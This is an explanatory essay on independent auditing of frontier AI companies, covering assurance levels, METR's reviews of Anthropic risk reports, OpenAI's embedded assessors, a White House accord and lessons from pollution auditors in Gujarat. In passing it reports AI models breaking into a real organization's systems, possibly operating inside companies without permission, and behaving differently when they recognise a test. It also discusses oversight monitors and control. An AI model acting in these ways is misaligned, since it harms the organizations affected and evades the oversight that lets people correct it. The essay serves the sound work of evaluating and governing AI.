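Some of the nearly 50 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and could get more work if the plan were adopted. But the plan would restrict auditors too, for example by making them disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving to or from an industry job.

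### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could mean that someone spent a week reading documents the company had picked, or that a team spent months in the building. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. In practice they would mean roughly this:

| Level | How the auditors work | What an outsider could believe after a good result |
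|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly examine a particular system | The system probably has the properties they tested, if the company was honest with them |
| AAL-2 | They see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole | The company's main safety claims probably hold for internal use as well as for products, unless someone set out to deceive the auditors |
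| AAL-3 | They take even less on trust and check more of the company's systems and procedures themselves | The claims probably hold even if the company was selective, though an elaborate deception might still succeed |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out any deception large enough to matter | The company is not hiding anything that would change the conclusion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

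Anyone who relies on an audit today therefore has to assume that the company didn't lie to the auditors. This is a smaller weakness than it may seem, because most of the problems with safety reports come from companies choosing favorable tests and writing reassuring summaries, which an auditor can catch without assuming bad faith. Lying to auditors also usually takes several employees, any of whom could expose it. But a company would be more tempted to lie if an honest answer would stop its most important product.

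### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, has done much of the outside work on Anthropic's risk reports. It used to be careful not to call itself an auditor, and wrote in a post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

METR's role has grown since then. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided its full and redacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and interviews. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the company had not adequately supported it.

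METR published its best-known review, on misalignment, on October 20, 2026. It assessed Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which based its case on eight claims. Among other things, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. The report also included Claude's review of the argument, which was not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

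Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the company's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

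This is much less reassuring than simple agreement. If a model is safe because it is too weak to do much harm, people learn little about whether the next one will be safe, and Anthropic's models have been getting more capable every few months. If the company had shown that its training reliably produced well-behaved models, the same conclusion would have held for longer.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever Anthropic's reason for withholding the examples, the public report gave readers too favorable a view of its monitoring, and only someone who had seen both versions could tell them so.

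This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions. The published criticism is some evidence that Anthropic will tolerate an unfavorable review, but the public might never have learned of a review it blocked.

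Anthropic also chose to hold these reviews. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so.

Outside scrutiny can help even before the reviewers reach a conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found a fourth case in which Claude had broken into a real organization's systems. In July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases. While gathering records to share with METR in August, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It might not have found the fourth case so soon if it hadn't been preparing records for METR.

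### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-October, METR had a team inside Anthropic. The six evaluators had company equipment and a workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasized that the company could not veto their findings.

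OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, introduced four organizations with different jobs:

- **Apollo Research** is to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** is to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
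- **Transluce** is to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** is to study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

The terms at the two companies differ in several ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with continuing access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
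| Scope | Risk assessments, using access similar to an employee's | Questions, models and training runs agreed with OpenAI |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, but Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Delay | METR published its reviews of the August report in October and November | OpenAI can ask assessors to wait before publishing |
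| Payment | METR has traditionally not charged AI companies for evaluations | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the program and OpenAI's choice of partners but thinks OpenAI has retreated from what Altman promised. The retreat may be temporary, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

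The ban on reporting results about internal models is in the small print, but it could keep the public from learning about serious dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst dangers may arise while the company is using the model privately. Transluce will examine at least one internal model. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release, but it can't tell the public.

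Apollo has a different restriction, which Mowshowitz quotes. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, Apollo has to leave this out if OpenAI won't confirm it and there is no written record. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also keeps Apollo from publishing true accounts that nobody wrote down.

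The assessors can at least tell readers about such limits. Apollo Research can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and didn't get. Readers of a system card, by contrast, rarely learn what its writers wanted to include and couldn't.

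Goodfire's role is further from auditing. Its main audience is OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but people shouldn't count it as a fourth independent check on OpenAI's claims.

Anthropic's terms are better as written, but redactions can still remove much of what makes an audit convincing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table showing which important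 evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on the same access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Experts could reasonably disagree about how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

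METR's light October review appeared without redactions, but most of the best evidence in its much deeper November assessment was redacted. This may happen often, because evaluators with more access learn more secrets. Their conclusions will tend to be better founded but harder for anyone else to check.

Google and Meta have allowed some outside assessment too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, both took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot study of whether AI agents might start operating inside a company without permission. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions other than the cases it noted in the text. Studying several companies over the same period also makes them easier to compare than separate agreements do.

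### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised to monitor the risks of their models, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies agreed in December:

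| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises |

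The accord's main achievement is extending outside auditing to companies that had done little of it. But the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing or publishing the audits. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The minimum standards that the auditor might check would not be due until a month later.

OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. A six-week study of selected tests would therefore apparently count, and a year-long investigation of a whole company might too. Both companies could then accurately say they had brought in outside evaluators as the accord required.

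### Who audits the auditors?

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she says the accord has a critical gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls, agree to test only some of them and then issue a favorable report.

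Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent reviews of the assessors' work. She also thinks accreditation would help in some cases. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules like these would probably bring it customers and make it harder for smaller organizations such as METR to compete. That is a good reason to question the details of her proposal, but the gap she describes is plain from the accord itself.

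Financial auditing had a similar problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines auditors, and barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a comparable body for AI auditors that could revoke their accreditation.

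An auditor's independence depends on more than money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to refuse the job.

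METR has published criticism of Anthropic's reports, which suggests it doesn't simply approve whatever it sees. But Gyges is right about its lack of authority. METR can describe a problem, but it can't order Anthropic to fix it or make the company renew its access. METR is at least well funded, with about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026, though Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than ten hours.

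Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and names Accenture, a large consultancy, as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help its clients adopt Claude, so it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation even if it owns no shares. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators.

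The arithmetic of the earlier invented example shows how much independence is worth. There, a good report from a company under commercial pressure raised an outsider's confidence only from 70% to 75%. Now suppose an auditor also examines the model, passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the company. If the auditor passes the model too, confidence rises to 93%:

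0.75 × 0.9 ÷ (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2) ≈ 0.93

If the auditor also feels pressure and passes 70% of unsafe models, confidence rises only to about 79%. If the auditor repeats the company's reasoning and so makes exactly the same mistakes, confidence stays at 75%.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from a study of factories in India, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

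Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed several things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually soon after the original visit.
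- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit for particles in the air. When the researchers had the same factories checked, 59% were over it. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests they wrote down whatever number the factory needed.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, where the client no longer chose and paid them and someone might check their figures. The false reports under the old system were therefore not due only to dishonest people becoming auditors.

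The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This probably happened because the regulator could punish factories, and honest reports made it more likely to find the ones that deserved punishment. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

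AI companies' current arrangements have few of these features:

| Gujarat's new system | Closest arrangement in AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | None. Companies choose their evaluators, and OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who work there |
| A fixed fee from a central fund | None, though Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot |
| Independent re-checks of a sample | No routine system, though outsiders can repeat some tests on released models |
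| Higher pay for accuracy | None |
| A regulator that receives the results and can act on them | Partial. Transluce's full report goes to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release but belongs to the same organization |

An evaluator that refuses payment from the companies it evaluates avoids one of the pressures the Gujarat auditors faced, but it may still lose its access if it publishes a harsh report. An organization that studies frontier models can't do much without that access. Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, don't depend on the companies for money, and the institute has published an account of unsanctioned behavior by Claude Mythos 5 in its own tests. But it also relies largely on companies' cooperation to test models before release.

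The companies could copy much of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. If the accord's six signatories each paid $20 million a year into a common fund, the fund would have $120 million a year for audits. An independent body could assign the auditors and pay a second team to repeat a sample of each audit. Only a handful of organizations are qualified, so the assignment couldn't be very random, but the companies would no longer be able to pick the most agreeable auditor.

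### What makes AI harder to audit

In Gujarat, everyone agreed on how to measure particles in a chimney and how many were too many, but AI auditors usually have no agreed measure or limit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, worries that talk of auditing and verification has got ahead of the science. She points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an increasingly powerful AI might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make clear, standardized claims about this that anyone could prove wrong. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests.

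How far an auditor can settle a claim therefore depends on the kind of claim. An auditor with access to the company's files can usually confirm or refute "We ran this test on the version we released." "Our monitoring catches 95% of dangerous actions" is harder to check, but auditors can plant examples of such actions and count how many the system catches. "The risk of catastrophe is very low" is a forecast that depends on partly untested theories. Auditors can expose bad arguments for it, as METR did, but they can't confirm it the way an accountant confirms a bank balance.

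Cotra proposes that companies publish more of the evidence about risk so that many researchers can debate it and develop better standards. But embedded evaluation exists partly because companies don't want to publish that evidence. METR may have learned a lot about how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, for example, but its November assessment was redacted, so other scientists can't use most of what it learned to improve their methods.

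An AI model can also behave differently if it recognizes that someone is testing it. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report and acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Auditors can reduce the problem by studying records of a model's ordinary work, but Anthropic's 481 million records were far too many for people to read. The company used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. Outside auditors would need similar help, and if they used the company's own model, they would be relying on the model they were supposed to check.

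Expertise is scarce too. Most people who understand how companies train frontier models work for those companies or used to. Strict rules against personal and professional ties would exclude many of the few qualified people, while loose rules would leave the problem Gyges describes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organizations with different skills work together, so that none needs to know everything. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that access matters, but so do expertise and repeatable tests.

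AI companies also release models much faster than auditors can assess them. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, and the company launched Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and findings to expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors could review things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a launch, less often than they test models.

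### Using an audit as advertising

An AI company can benefit from an audit as soon as it announces one. In October, readers saw headlines saying that Anthropic had given outsiders access and could not silence them, weeks before METR published anything based on its wider access. OpenAI got similar publicity in November, although Transluce was not due to start until December. If an audit later goes badly or never finishes, fewer people may hear about that than heard the announcement.

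A company can also quote an audit accurately and still mislead people. After METR's October review, an Anthropic salesperson could truthfully have told a bank that independent experts agreed the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low. The bank would not have learned that the experts based this conclusion mainly on the models' limited capabilities, or that they found the company's evidence inadequate. As Desai points out, customers may mistake a narrow finding for an endorsement of the whole system. A bank worried about leaked customer records would have learned almost nothing from even a favorable review of catastrophic misalignment.

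The evaluators gain publicity as well. Apollo Research promotes its own monitoring product, Watcher, and being chosen by OpenAI is a good recommendation. An evaluator that wants to be invited back, and to sell to other AI companies, has reasons to soften its criticism. Apollo may still be rigorous, since its reputation would suffer if it missed something serious.

Auditors could limit this kind of advertising through their contracts. They could require any company that cites their review to quote the main conclusion in full, state the date, the models covered and the assurance level, and link to the report. They could also reserve the right to correct the company publicly. Under these terms, any advertisement that mentioned the low risk in METR's case would also have to mention the weak evidence, so most marketing departments would probably leave the review out.

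Securities law has a stronger version of this rule. A company can't name an accountant or other expert as having prepared or certified part of its registration statement without that expert's written consent. Investors can sue the expert as well as the company if that part turns out to be false. An AI auditor with the same liability would be much more careful about what companies attributed to it, but might also refuse to give an opinion on anything as uncertain as catastrophic risk.
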